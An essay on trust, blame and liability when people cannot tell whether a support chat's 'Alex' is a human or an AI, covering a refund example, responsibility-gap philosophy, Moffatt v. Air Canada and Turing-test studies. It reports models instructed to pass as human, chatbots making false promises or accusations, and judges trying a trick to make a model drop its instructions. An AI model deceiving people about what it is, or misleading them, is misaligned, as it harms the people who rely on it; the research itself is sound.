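# Trust and blame when people cannot tell whether they are dealing with a human or an AI

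## What changes when the counterpart might be a machine

People now buy, complain, argue and make friends through chat windows and phone lines that give little sign of whether their counterpart is a person or an AI system. Such systems are usually built on a large language model, which is software that writes fluent replies to whatever the user types. People who cannot tell which they are dealing with must decide, on poor information, how far to trust the counterpart and whom to hold responsible if things go wrong. The usual remedy is identity disclosure, which means telling people that the counterpart is an AI. It is less clear whether disclosure changes what people do or mainly changes who bears the loss.

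Suppose a customer returns a pair of boots and asks about her refund in the shop's support chat. "Alex" answers within seconds, apologises for the delay and writes that the full price will be back on her card by Friday. She relies on this and spends the money. But the boots were a sale item, for which the shop gives only store credit, so no refund comes. She could have caught the mistake in two minutes by reading the shop's policy page. She thought Alex was probably a bot but wasn't sure.

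### What Alex is, and what the customer takes Alex for

Alex is either a human or an AI, and the customer may believe either one or be unsure. Being unsure (identity ambiguity) differs from being confidently wrong. An unsure customer has a reason to check the policy page, while a customer who is certain that Alex is a human employee has only her usual caution with shop staff to make her check.

A counterpart can be human or AI, and a person can believe it is human, believe it is AI, or be unsure. Researchers have observed all six combinations. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI agents as ordinary teammates in groups of three that worked together by text chat. Participants then judged whether each teammate had been human or AI, or answered "not sure".

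| Actual teammate | Judged human | Judged AI | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgements) | 358 | 217 | 110 |
| Human (887 judgements) | 495 | 245 | 147 |

People judged the AI teammates to be "human" more often than "AI", and more than a quarter of their verdicts on human teammates were "AI". About one verdict in six was "not sure", for both human and AI teammates. The answers did not record how confident people were, so some of the 358 wrong verdicts may have been near-guesses.

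Whether Alex is a human or an AI affects the customer through Alex's behavior, such as how often the answers are wrong and how quickly they come. Her belief about which it is affects her through her expectations, and would do so even if every word on the screen were the same. Researchers who want to separate these effects have to vary both the actual identity and the believed one, but the usual experiment varies only one of them.

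Often only the participant's belief about the counterpart changes. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, an AI wrote every political message and only the label differed. Around nine in ten participants believed the label they saw. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so this group was hardly a neutral baseline. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* likewise compares the same chatbot under a human label and an AI label. The researchers excluded 87 participants who doubted that they had been talking to a human, then checked whether the exclusion could explain their result. Excluding them is sensible for comparing two firm beliefs, but it removes the people who were unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI.

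Researchers have long announced the counterpart's identity to participants. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, which covers research on virtual humans, found that studies of the counterpart's identity generally introduce the character as a person or a computer before the interaction begins. Research on human-AI teams has also mostly disclosed the AI, according to Yan and colleagues.

Other researchers keep participants' belief about their partner constant and vary whether the partner is a human or an AI. In the first study in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, every participant was told that the partner was human, which was true for only some of them. The second study varied both the actual source and the label, giving four groups, so it can separate the effects of the two. One weakness is that two of the four groups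 came from the first study, so the label comparison uses data from two rounds of collection.

Mislabelling is an easier way to isolate the effect of belief. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers rated human-written headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when the headlines were falsely labelled as AI-generated. Comparisons of actual humans with actual machines can mislead because much else differs between them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found that people rated artificial agents as less likeable and less competent than humans when the two looked different, but neither difference was significant when they looked alike. Some apparent reactions to machines may therefore be reactions to their appearance.

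Researchers can also ask people what they think they are talking to. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in chatbots, distinguishes more clearly than most designs do between what researchers told participants about their partner and what participants themselves thought it was. Participants talked only with AI, then answered a separate question about each, with "I cannot tell" as one of the options.

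### Trust before the error, and answering for it afterwards

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of why people use machines too much or too little, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a person or a machine, so the definition fits whether Alex is a human or an AI. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case spending the money, and it does not always match the customer's level of trust. A customer may distrust Alex but rely on the chat anyway because the shop has no phone line.

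Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the counterpart can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the counterpart's capabilities, and undertrust is trust that falls short of them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that Lee and See called undertrust "distrust". *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust in AI systems, expresses calibration as estimated trust minus estimated trustworthiness, with a tolerance band around zero that should be narrower where the risks are higher.

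*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. Such a count cannot show whether people trusted the AI or merely had no better option.

When people can't tell whether they are dealing with a human or a bot, the main loss is in what Lee and See call resolution, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose human agents are right 95% of the time and bots 85%, six in ten agents called Alex are bots, and a customer expects every Alex to be right 89% of the time. Her trust is correct on average but wrong in every chat, four points too high for each bot and six too low for each human.

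A customer's reasons for trusting may also be misplaced. Lee and See trace trust to information about performance, process and purpose, which roughly correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in trust between people. For example, an apology is some evidence of goodwill if it comes from an employee, but if it comes from a bot, it mostly shows how the shop set the bot up.

When the refund doesn't arrive, the customer may want someone to explain and correct the mistake, to know whose fault it was, or just to get her money. These are separate wants, and people easily confuse the words for them.

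Accountability addresses people's wish for an explanation. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the definition works well enough for a shop. Transparency alone does not meet it, though companies might like it to, because transparency need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. A line at the top of the chat saying that Alex is an AI provides transparency but gives the customer nobody to question.

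Blame is the moral judgement that someone is at fault for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes it from the causal sense in which a hurricane is "to blame" for a wrecked harbour. In *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) say that people reach this moral judgement by noticing that something violated a norm and asking whether an agent caused it and meant to. If the act was intentional, people weigh the agent's reasons. If it was not, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the outcome and could have done so.

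If Alex is a human who misread the policy, people judge the mistake on the unintentional path. Staff ought to know the returns policy, and Alex could have looked it up. If Alex is a bot, the process may stop earlier, since Malle and colleagues hold that people direct blame at agents able to understand norms and adjust their behaviour to them. People can still blame someone else, as they blame a dog's owner for a bite because the owner could and should have used a leash. The deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use with the public, is in a comparable position. Philosophers have long disputed whether this is always so, or whether some harms fall into a "responsibility gap" where nobody can fairly answer for them.

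Malle and colleagues leave the word "responsibility" out of their model because they consider it hopelessly ambiguous. People use it to mean causing a harm, having a duty to prevent it, or deserving blame. Participants asked who was "responsible" for Alex's mistake may therefore answer differently from participants asked who was to blame.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and a person can be liable even if nobody blames them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) describes two forms. Under strict liability, a firm that blasts with dynamite pays for the injuries it causes, however careful it was. Under fault liability, a driver pays only for failing to act as a reasonable person would, but still pays if they couldn't meet that standard through no fault of their own.

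Most European legal systems make an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong (Wicke 2012, *Vicarious Liability*). But the employee must have committed a wrongful act. The customer's lawyer can look for one if Alex is a person, but it is not obvious where to look if Alex is software. Contract law may help, because a company remains bound by its contract when it leaves the performance to others.

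### What knowing is worth

This example uses invented numbers to show when it helps the customer to know whether Alex is a human or a bot. A human agent gives a wrong answer 5% of the time and a bot 15%. A wrong answer costs her 15. Checking the answer costs 2, including her time, and always catches the mistake. She thinks there is a 60% chance that Alex is a bot, so the chance of a wrong answer is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%.

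| What she knows | Chance of error | Expected loss without a check | Best choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% likely a bot | 11% | 1.65 | Rely | 1.65 |
| Alex is a bot | 15% | 2.25 | Check | 2.00 |
| Alex is human | 5% | 0.75 | Rely | 0.75 |

When she doesn't know whether she is dealing with a bot or a human, she does not check, because not checking costs 1.65 on average and checking costs 2. If she always knew, she would check the bots and rely on the humans, at an average cost of 0.6 × 2.00 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.50. Knowing is therefore worth 1.65 − 1.50 = 0.15 per chat. Statisticians call this the expected value of perfect information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that information has value only if it changes the decision.

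That condition can fail even when the bot errs more than twice as often as a human. If the bot's error rate were 12%, the expected loss from relying on a known bot would be 1.80, so she would not check it either, and disclosure would be worth nothing to her. The value of disclosure also depends on how strongly she already suspects a bot. At the original error rates, she would check unprompted once she was more than 83% sure that Alex was a bot. Disclosure is worth most, about 0.21, to a customer at that threshold, and nothing to one who already knows whether Alex is a bot.

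A similar pattern holds for disclosing how accurate an AI is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), on AI advice in lie detection, works through the cases and finds that knowing an AI is more accurate changes a person's choice only when the AI becomes accurate enough for that person to switch to its answer.

Relying on Alex is the right choice given what she knows, so better judgement would not recover the 0.15 loss. A label could recover it, because the loss arises from her inability to tell the situations apart. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates losses of this kind from losses due to relying too much or too little.

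A customer who is certain that a bot is human skips reading the policy and loses 2.25 on average instead of 2.00. One who is certain that a human is a bot reads it and spends 2.00 instead of losing 0.75 on average. False suspicion therefore costs her 1.25, while false confidence costs 0.25. This seems at odds with *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model of how long workers should spend checking AI output, which advises erring "in the paranoid direction". Workers in that model can check a little more or a little less, but the customer either reads the policy or does not, and which mistake is worse for her depends on the stakes. If an error costs 25 instead of 15, false confidence costs her 1.75 and false suspicion only 0.75.

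Disclosure also gives the customer more work. Over a hundred chats at the original rates, it cuts the errors that catch her out from eleven to two because she now carries out sixty checks. Her total cost falls only from 165 to 150, and the shop's bot is no more accurate than before.

Now suppose that humans and bots both err 11% of the time. The customer relies on Alex's answer either way, so knowing whether Alex is a human or a bot cannot improve her choice. It may still matter for accountability, including whether an employee can explain the mistake, whom she blames, and whether there is a wrongful act for which the employer is legally responsible. Disclosure could even harm the customer. Suppose the shop used to compensate customers for every mistaken promise, at an average cost of 1.65 per chat, but now treats its AI notice as a warning that they rely on Alex at their own risk. Behaviour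 in the chat and the total loss stay the same, but the customer now bears all of the loss.

Whether real notices work like this is partly an empirical question and partly a legal one. Philosophers dispute who can fairly be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. Detection tests measure how often people can tell whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, and experiments on trust, blame and disclosure measure how people respond when they know or are unsure. Surveys and reported incidents are closer to everyday life but seldom isolate a cause. Statutes, court rulings and company disclaimers are the evidence for who has to pay.

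## Philosophical arguments about who is responsible

If Alex is a bot, the customer cannot sensibly blame it, and philosophers disagree about whether she can blame anyone else. A slide in a 1979 IBM presentation stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that organisations now let computers make high-stakes decisions in more and more fields.

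### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from a condition most people accept in everyday life, that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose how to act on them. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by supplying a manual that lists what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house while its owner is using it normally, the owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't expect a candle to explode when they use it.

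Learning systems upset this arrangement. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so its makers can't inspect that knowledge directly and can only test the network. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, which requires their makers to permit errors. Matthias imagines a lift like this that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings, and the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent what it did. Human supervision doesn't restore control if the machine has more information than the supervisor or reacts faster, or if supervision costs too much. Because society won't give up such machines, Matthias concludes that nobody will be justly responsible for some of the harms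 they cause.

Alex fits about half of this description. No programmer wrote a rule allowing cash refunds on sale boots, and nobody could have found such a rule in the model's weights. But a support bot does not usually retrain itself while it is in use, so the shop can test it before making it available to customers.

A bigger difficulty is that the shop could foresee that Alex would mislead some customers about some returns, even if it could not foresee that Alex would mislead this customer about these boots. At the 15% error rate in the earlier example, this would happen in about one chat in seven. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer, because a figure for how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. But ordinary judgements of negligence do not require certainty. A restaurant that knows one in seven of its oysters is bad can hardly excuse serving them by saying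 it didn't know which ones were bad. Matthias does allow, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning of the dangers, but treats this as a separate point, although it is the main issue in the case of the boots.

### Punishment, payment and explanation

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons and also considers whether the machine itself could be to blame. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers warned that it might attack the wrong people, the commander did not choose the target, and the weapon cannot suffer, so punishing it is pointless. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow sees it as a reason not to use the weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible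 for each killing.

An everyday version might involve a moderation bot that publicly calls a forum member a fraudster. The developer had warned that the bot could make false accusations, the volunteer who runs the forum never saw the post, and deleting the bot punishes nobody. But few people think that someone must be responsible for every forum notice, as someone must be for every killing. The volunteer also seems fairly culpable for switching on the bot after that warning.

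Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates the question of who pays from the question of who deserves punishment. The first is easier to settle, since the law can make companies pay regardless of fault, or an insurance fund can compensate victims. Retributive blame, the judgement that someone deserves to suffer for a wrong, requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. People have a strong desire to blame in this way. In experiments that Danaher cites, they punish those who break group norms even when this leaves them worse off, and they fit the punishment more to what the offender deserves than to what would deter others. As robots cause more harm, people will look for somebody to blame. But the robots won't meet the conditions for retributive blame, their makers will seldom have intended or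 recklessly risked the harm, and when a large team builds a robot, each member bears less of the blame.

Suppose a travel company's chatbot tells a woman she doesn't need a visa, border officers turn her back, and she misses her brother's wedding. The company refunds everything, but she still wants someone to blame. Perhaps nobody wronged her badly enough to justify her anger.

A strict retributivist could reply that nothing is missing, since no guilty person has gone unpunished. Danaher accepts this but worries about what people will do with their unsatisfied desire to punish someone. They may find a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that gives them no one to blame. Danaher also notes that a manufacturer who deserves blame has an incentive to build robots that attract the blame instead, for instance by making them more humanlike. A support bot that has a first name and often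 apologises is at least a step in that direction, whether or not the shop intended it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems, of which Matthias identified only the culpability gap.

| Gap | What is missing | Example in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who is blameworthy for the harm | Alex promises the refund although the developer, the shop and the employee who wrote its instructions all took reasonable care |
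| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the reasons for what happened | An employee sends a reply that an AI drafted and cannot tell the customer why she supposedly qualifies |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A council's benefits chat turns a claimant away, and the council refers questions to a contractor that keeps its software secret |
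| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | The manager of the chat counts closed conversations and regards accuracy as the supplier's business |

Learning software is only one cause of these gaps. Large organisations produced culpability gaps long before AI, because many people each did a small part of what went wrong. Secrecy can make a simple program as hard to challenge as a complicated one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare software of some US states.

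They also give a reason to doubt that Alex's case contains a culpability gap. A manager who deploys a system knowing that nobody can predict its behavior can be culpable for that decision. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, goes further and denies that there is a culpability gap, while accepting the gaps in accountability and active responsibility. This view seems about right for customer service, where the deployer can monitor errors and switch the bot off at any time, but it is less convincing for a harm that nobody had reason to look for.

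### No gap, too many people, or the wrong person

Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. They think society can accept such failures in AI too, provided the risk is as low as technically feasible and no individual carries an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide what is feasible. A chatbot supplier may honestly believe it did everything that could be expected of it, and the people its customers serve may reasonably disagree.

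In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) argues that technology creates no such gap, because responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of technology. The practice includes judging someone's character by an act, demanding reasons for it, and imposing consequences, and one of these can make sense where another does not. If Alex is a bot, the customer cannot judge its character careless, but she can demand reasons from the shop, and the shop can correct or withdraw the bot. People have long done something similar with dogs, small children and companies. This is a good reply to the claim that people have no way to respond to harm done by learning machines. It is a weaker reply to Danaher, because correcting a bot does not give the woman who missed the wedding anyone who deserved to be corrected.

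Danaher has since defended some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) suggests that machines could relieve people of choices so painful that whoever made them would suffer for it. This might apply to a helpline that must decide which of two desperate callers has to wait, but it does not apply to a refund on boots.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI harms tend to have too many responsible people. By responsible, Kiener means answerable: others can reasonably ask a person to explain and justify her part in a harm. She is answerable if she caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver would insult the child's parents if he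 said that it had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that reasons still apply after people fail to act on them. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, make it up to them another way, or at least apologise. Similarly, a driver who has a duty to guard against accidents must do the next best thing after one happens, which includes answering to the family. Kiener calls this an inference to the best explanation, not a "knockdown argument", and concedes that most philosophers do not count such answerability as genuine moral responsibility.

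In the boots example, several people meet the conditions. The developer trained the model, an employee wrote its instructions and left out the rule on sale items, and a manager approved the launch. Having made only a small contribution may make someone's duty to answer less pressing, but it doesn't cancel the duty, and neither does the fact that others contributed. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because the customer cannot in practice question everyone, and singling out one or two of them would be arbitrary and unjust.

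Matthias and Kiener can both be right, since Matthias's conditions concern blame and Kiener's concern answering. The remaining dispute is whether people still need blame once they have answers. Kiener doubts it, and challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to show what blame would add. Kiener allows that blame may be appropriate if the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. This approach would satisfy some victims, but Danaher's evidence on the desire to punish suggests that many would want more.

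People may blame someone for a harm even when nobody is fairly responsible for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automation and the press coverage of them, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France Airbus in 2009. It finds that blame can fall on a person who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Case studies of famous accidents can show that this happens, but not how often.

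A customer in a support chat can blame an employee for what an AI wrote. A bot might promise a refund and then hand the angry customer to an employee who had no say in the promise and who may use the same name as the bot. Or an employee might handle several chats at once, with a few seconds to check each reply that an AI drafts. If the customer believes she dealt with one human throughout, the employee gets all the blame.

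### When nobody can say what Alex is

Most of these arguments would work just as well if everyone knew what had caused the harm. Matthias's executive, for example, knows that a lift kept him waiting. Identity ambiguity adds a different problem, because someone may be responsible for a harm even though the harmed person cannot find out who or what acted. This is a gap in knowledge, as distinct from a gap in fact, where no one is responsible.

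Suppose Alex is an employee who didn't bother to look up the policy. Alex is to blame for the mistake, but the customer, who suspects a bot, cannot tell whether anyone is. Now suppose Alex is instead an AI, labeled as one by the shop, and everyone involved took reasonable care. If Matthias is right, nobody is responsible, but the customer at least knows what she was dealing with. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes a related proposal, to replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

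Matthias's argument concerns makers who cannot predict what their machine will do. In the chat, the shop knows whether Alex is a human or an AI, but the customer does not. The shop can exploit this by blaming "the system" for an employee's carelessness, or by promising to speak to a colleague who does not exist, because the customer cannot check either story.

An AI label would close only part of this gap. She would learn from it what wrote the message, but not who wrote the bot's instructions or whether anyone had warned the shop about sale items. She needs to know both to find the people who, on Kiener's account, owe her an answer.

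Not knowing whether Alex is a human or an AI also makes it harder to resent Alex. Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* introduced the term "reactive attitudes" for feelings, such as resentment and gratitude, that people have in response to the good or ill will of others. When a stranger treads on someone's hand, the pain is the same whether it was an accident or malice, but only malice or contempt gives grounds for resentment. Strawson described two ways those grounds can disappear. The act may turn out to have shown no ill will, for example because somebody pushed the stranger. Or the other party may be unable to take part in ordinary moral relations, like a very young child. In the second case, people adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, and manage, train or avoid the other party rather than quarrel with it.

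Resentment is therefore fitting if Alex is a careless employee, but not if Alex is a conscientious one to whom the shop gave an out-of-date policy. If Alex is a program, there was no good or ill will behind the message, and the sensible response is to report the fault and rely on the chat less. Danaher illustrates the alternative, getting angry at the machine, with Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Anger at a car is plainly unfitting. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) examines whether anger at AI systems, which can seem much more like agents, is unfitting too.

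The customer cannot settle into either attitude. When deciding whether to check the policy, she could use the 60% chance that Alex was a bot to pick the option with the better expected outcome, but she cannot average her resentment as easily. She can hold it conditionally ("if you are a person, that was careless"), but she learns little from expressing it, because a contrite employee and a well-instructed bot would send much the same reply. If she drops the matter, she may be treating a person like a faulty appliance, and if she sends an angry message, it may reach nobody except perhaps whoever reads the complaints.

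Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who cannot direct such feelings at a legitimate target will become helpless and sceptical about whether anyone can understand wrongs or put them right. This is a psychological prediction, so experiments on blame are a better guide to it than argument. How much the loss matters morally is also unsettled, and *Responsibility gaps and technology* lists the significance of the reactive attitudes among the key open questions in the debate. Philosophers who think that being responsible just is being a fitting target of resentment or gratitude will take the customer's predicament seriously, while others may give it less weight.

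### Holding the deployer answerable either way

One remedy is to hold the shop responsible for everything that appears under its name in the chat, so that responsibility does not depend on whether Alex is a person or a program. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, holding the airline responsible for its chatbot's statements.

There are good reasons for the rule. The shop meets both of Kiener's conditions whether Alex is a human or an AI, because it set up the chat and owes its customers some care about what they read there. It also has the records. The rule offers a way out of Kiener's dilemma too. Kiener thinks that a suitably placed person can take responsibility by declaring it, and that others may then hold that person answerable without being arbitrary. A shop that publicly accepts responsibility for its chat has done this in advance, so the customer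 need not choose between the developer, the manager and whoever wrote the instructions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would ask for more. Their tracing condition requires at least one human to understand what the system can and cannot do and to recognise that others may legitimately hold her responsible for it, so the shop would have to give somebody that job.

Danaher considers a stricter rule of this sort, modelled on the responsibility of military commanders for their troops, and sees several risks. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his soldiers' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people find the verdict unjust. A similar rule for companies might punish managers who did nothing wrong and discourage useful products. These worries are much weaker if the shop only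 has to answer and faces no punishment. But the rule then achieves less. On Kiener's account, a party that answers can still escape liability by showing that it took proper care, so the customer could get a full and honest answer but no money.

If the shop also had to compensate the customer for every error, her losses would no longer depend on whether Alex is a human or a bot, and a label would not change them. With the figures from the earlier example, the shop would pay an average of 2.25 per bot chat and 0.75 per human chat. It would have reason to improve the bot, or to go back to human staff if the bot saved less than 1.50 per chat in wages. With or without a label, the customer would stop checking, even in bot chats, where a check costs less than the errors it prevents.

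Compensation is not an apology, however. An apology normally comes from whoever did the wrong, and its worth depends partly on what that person feels. The lorry driver can regret having killed the child in a way that his employer cannot. If Alex is an employee, a letter from head office is a poor substitute for an apology from the person who misled the customer. If Alex is a bot, head office can at least apologise for its own decision to use it, which is worth more than an automatic "sorry". So the apology the customer should want depends on whether Alex was a person or a bot, which the rule allows the shop not to disclose. People are also reluctant to accept a company in place of its members. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers punished and was not content with fines on the banks.

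Explanations raise the same problem. An employee can say what she thought the policy was. A customer who asks a model why it promised the refund gets at best a causal history, because machines cannot justify what they do, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. For Kiener, an answer need not be technical, so the shop could explain why it launched a bot without the rule on sale items. That would explain the shop's conduct but not the message. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) bases the need for explanation on the people whom a decision affects, who can demand reasons for it. On that view, the shop should have to tell the customer what Alex was, at least when she asks after something has gone wrong. The deployer rule also does not govern what happens inside the company. A shop can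 answer politely to the customer and then discipline the employee who sent the AI's draft, which only moves the moral crumple zone out of public view.

Above all, the rule works only if the victim can find the deployer. A stranger who befriends a man by text message and talks him into a bad investment may be a swindler, a bot that a swindler runs, or a swindler who types only the difficult parts. There is no responsibility gap here, since somebody set out to rob him, but he doesn't know who. Danaher raises a related difficulty about harms that nobody intended, because scattered groups of people can now build AI systems together without any organisation that could take responsibility for them. The victim could turn to the messaging service or his bank, which he can identify, but it is less obvious that either contributed to the harm in Kiener's sense. A duty to label bots would not help him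 much, because people who hide their own names are unlikely to comply with it.

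## Tests of whether people can tell, and whether AI systems admit it

The customer who returned the boots can try to work out from the conversation whether Alex is a human or an AI, or she can ask. Researchers have tested how well each approach works, mostly using the Turing test for the first. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A human judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners, called witnesses, and decides who is human. The test measures how often people can tell a machine from a person, though whether it measures intelligence is controversial.

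### Two designs with different scores

In the two-party version of the Turing test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. In the three-party version, which was Turing's own, she talks to a human and a machine at the same time, knowing there is one of each, and says which one she thinks is human.

A score of 50% means different things in three-party and two-party tests. If judges in a three-party test pick the machine half the time, the machine is doing as well as the people it competes against. In a two-party test, the machine's score also depends on how readily judges say "human". A judge who calls everyone human gives the machine a score of 100% without distinguishing machines from people. So a two-party score means little without the score that real people got from the same judges.

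*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used the two-party design with five-minute chats. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, less often than they did actual humans (67%). When the researchers repeated the test with undergraduates, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time and actual humans 71%.

A rough conversion from two-party to three-party scores shows how much the test's design matters. Suppose a three-party judge decides separately whether each witness is human, and tosses a coin if she reaches the same verdict on both. She would pick the machine as the human at a rate of 50% plus half the difference between the machine's two-party score and the human's. GPT-4's score would fall from 54% to 43.5%, and GPT-4o's from 77% to 53%. Real judges can do better because they can compare the two conversations directly.

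The mix of humans and bots also affects overall accuracy. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an online two-party game with more than 1.5 million players. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of two-minute chats overall, but in only 60% of chats with a bot. The same players would have had a lower overall score if more of their partners had been bots.

### The three-party test of 2026

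In earlier three-party tests, judges spotted the language model more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested newer models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge had up to five minutes and saw both chats side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging app. The 1,023 games had a median of only eight messages.

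The machine witnesses were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The researchers told every language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. In some games they added a persona prompt, which told the model to act as a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and fond of slang. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

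| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program about sixty years older. The result therefore depends as much on the instructions as on the model, and anyone who deploys a model can write instructions.

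A machine "passes" when judges fail to tell it from a human, which would also happen if they were bored and clicking at random. The scores of ELIZA and GPT-4o, both clearly below 50%, help to rule this out because they show that the judges could recognise a poor imitation.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, which is strange in a different way. If they could find no difference between the model and a person, they should have picked it about half the time. They evidently did notice a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each witness with their own idea of a human, and that the model's persona, a slangy nineteen-year-old, matched this idea better than many real people did. The human witnesses were not told to play this persona, and might have scored as well if they had been. On Prolific, where the average participant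 was 39, judges picked the model over the real person in three games out of four.

Because five minutes is short, the researchers also ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new Prolific participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over the humans was only marginally significant. LLaMa-3.1 did somewhat worse than in the short games on Prolific, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but they still could not reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1 from a person.

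### Questions and cues

Judges made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61% of the five-minute games, and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had expected.

The most accurate judges were the few who typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a well-known trick for making a model abandon its instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models have learned from a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind. Jones and Bergen caution that the odd tactics may not themselves improve accuracy, since people who are good at the game may be more likely to try them.

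When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Their verdicts were more accurate when they relied on how the witness handled questions, or on the witness not knowing something any AI would know. A human Alex who knows the returns policy by heart doesn't show that kind of gap in knowledge, so customers lack one of the better signs that Alex is human.

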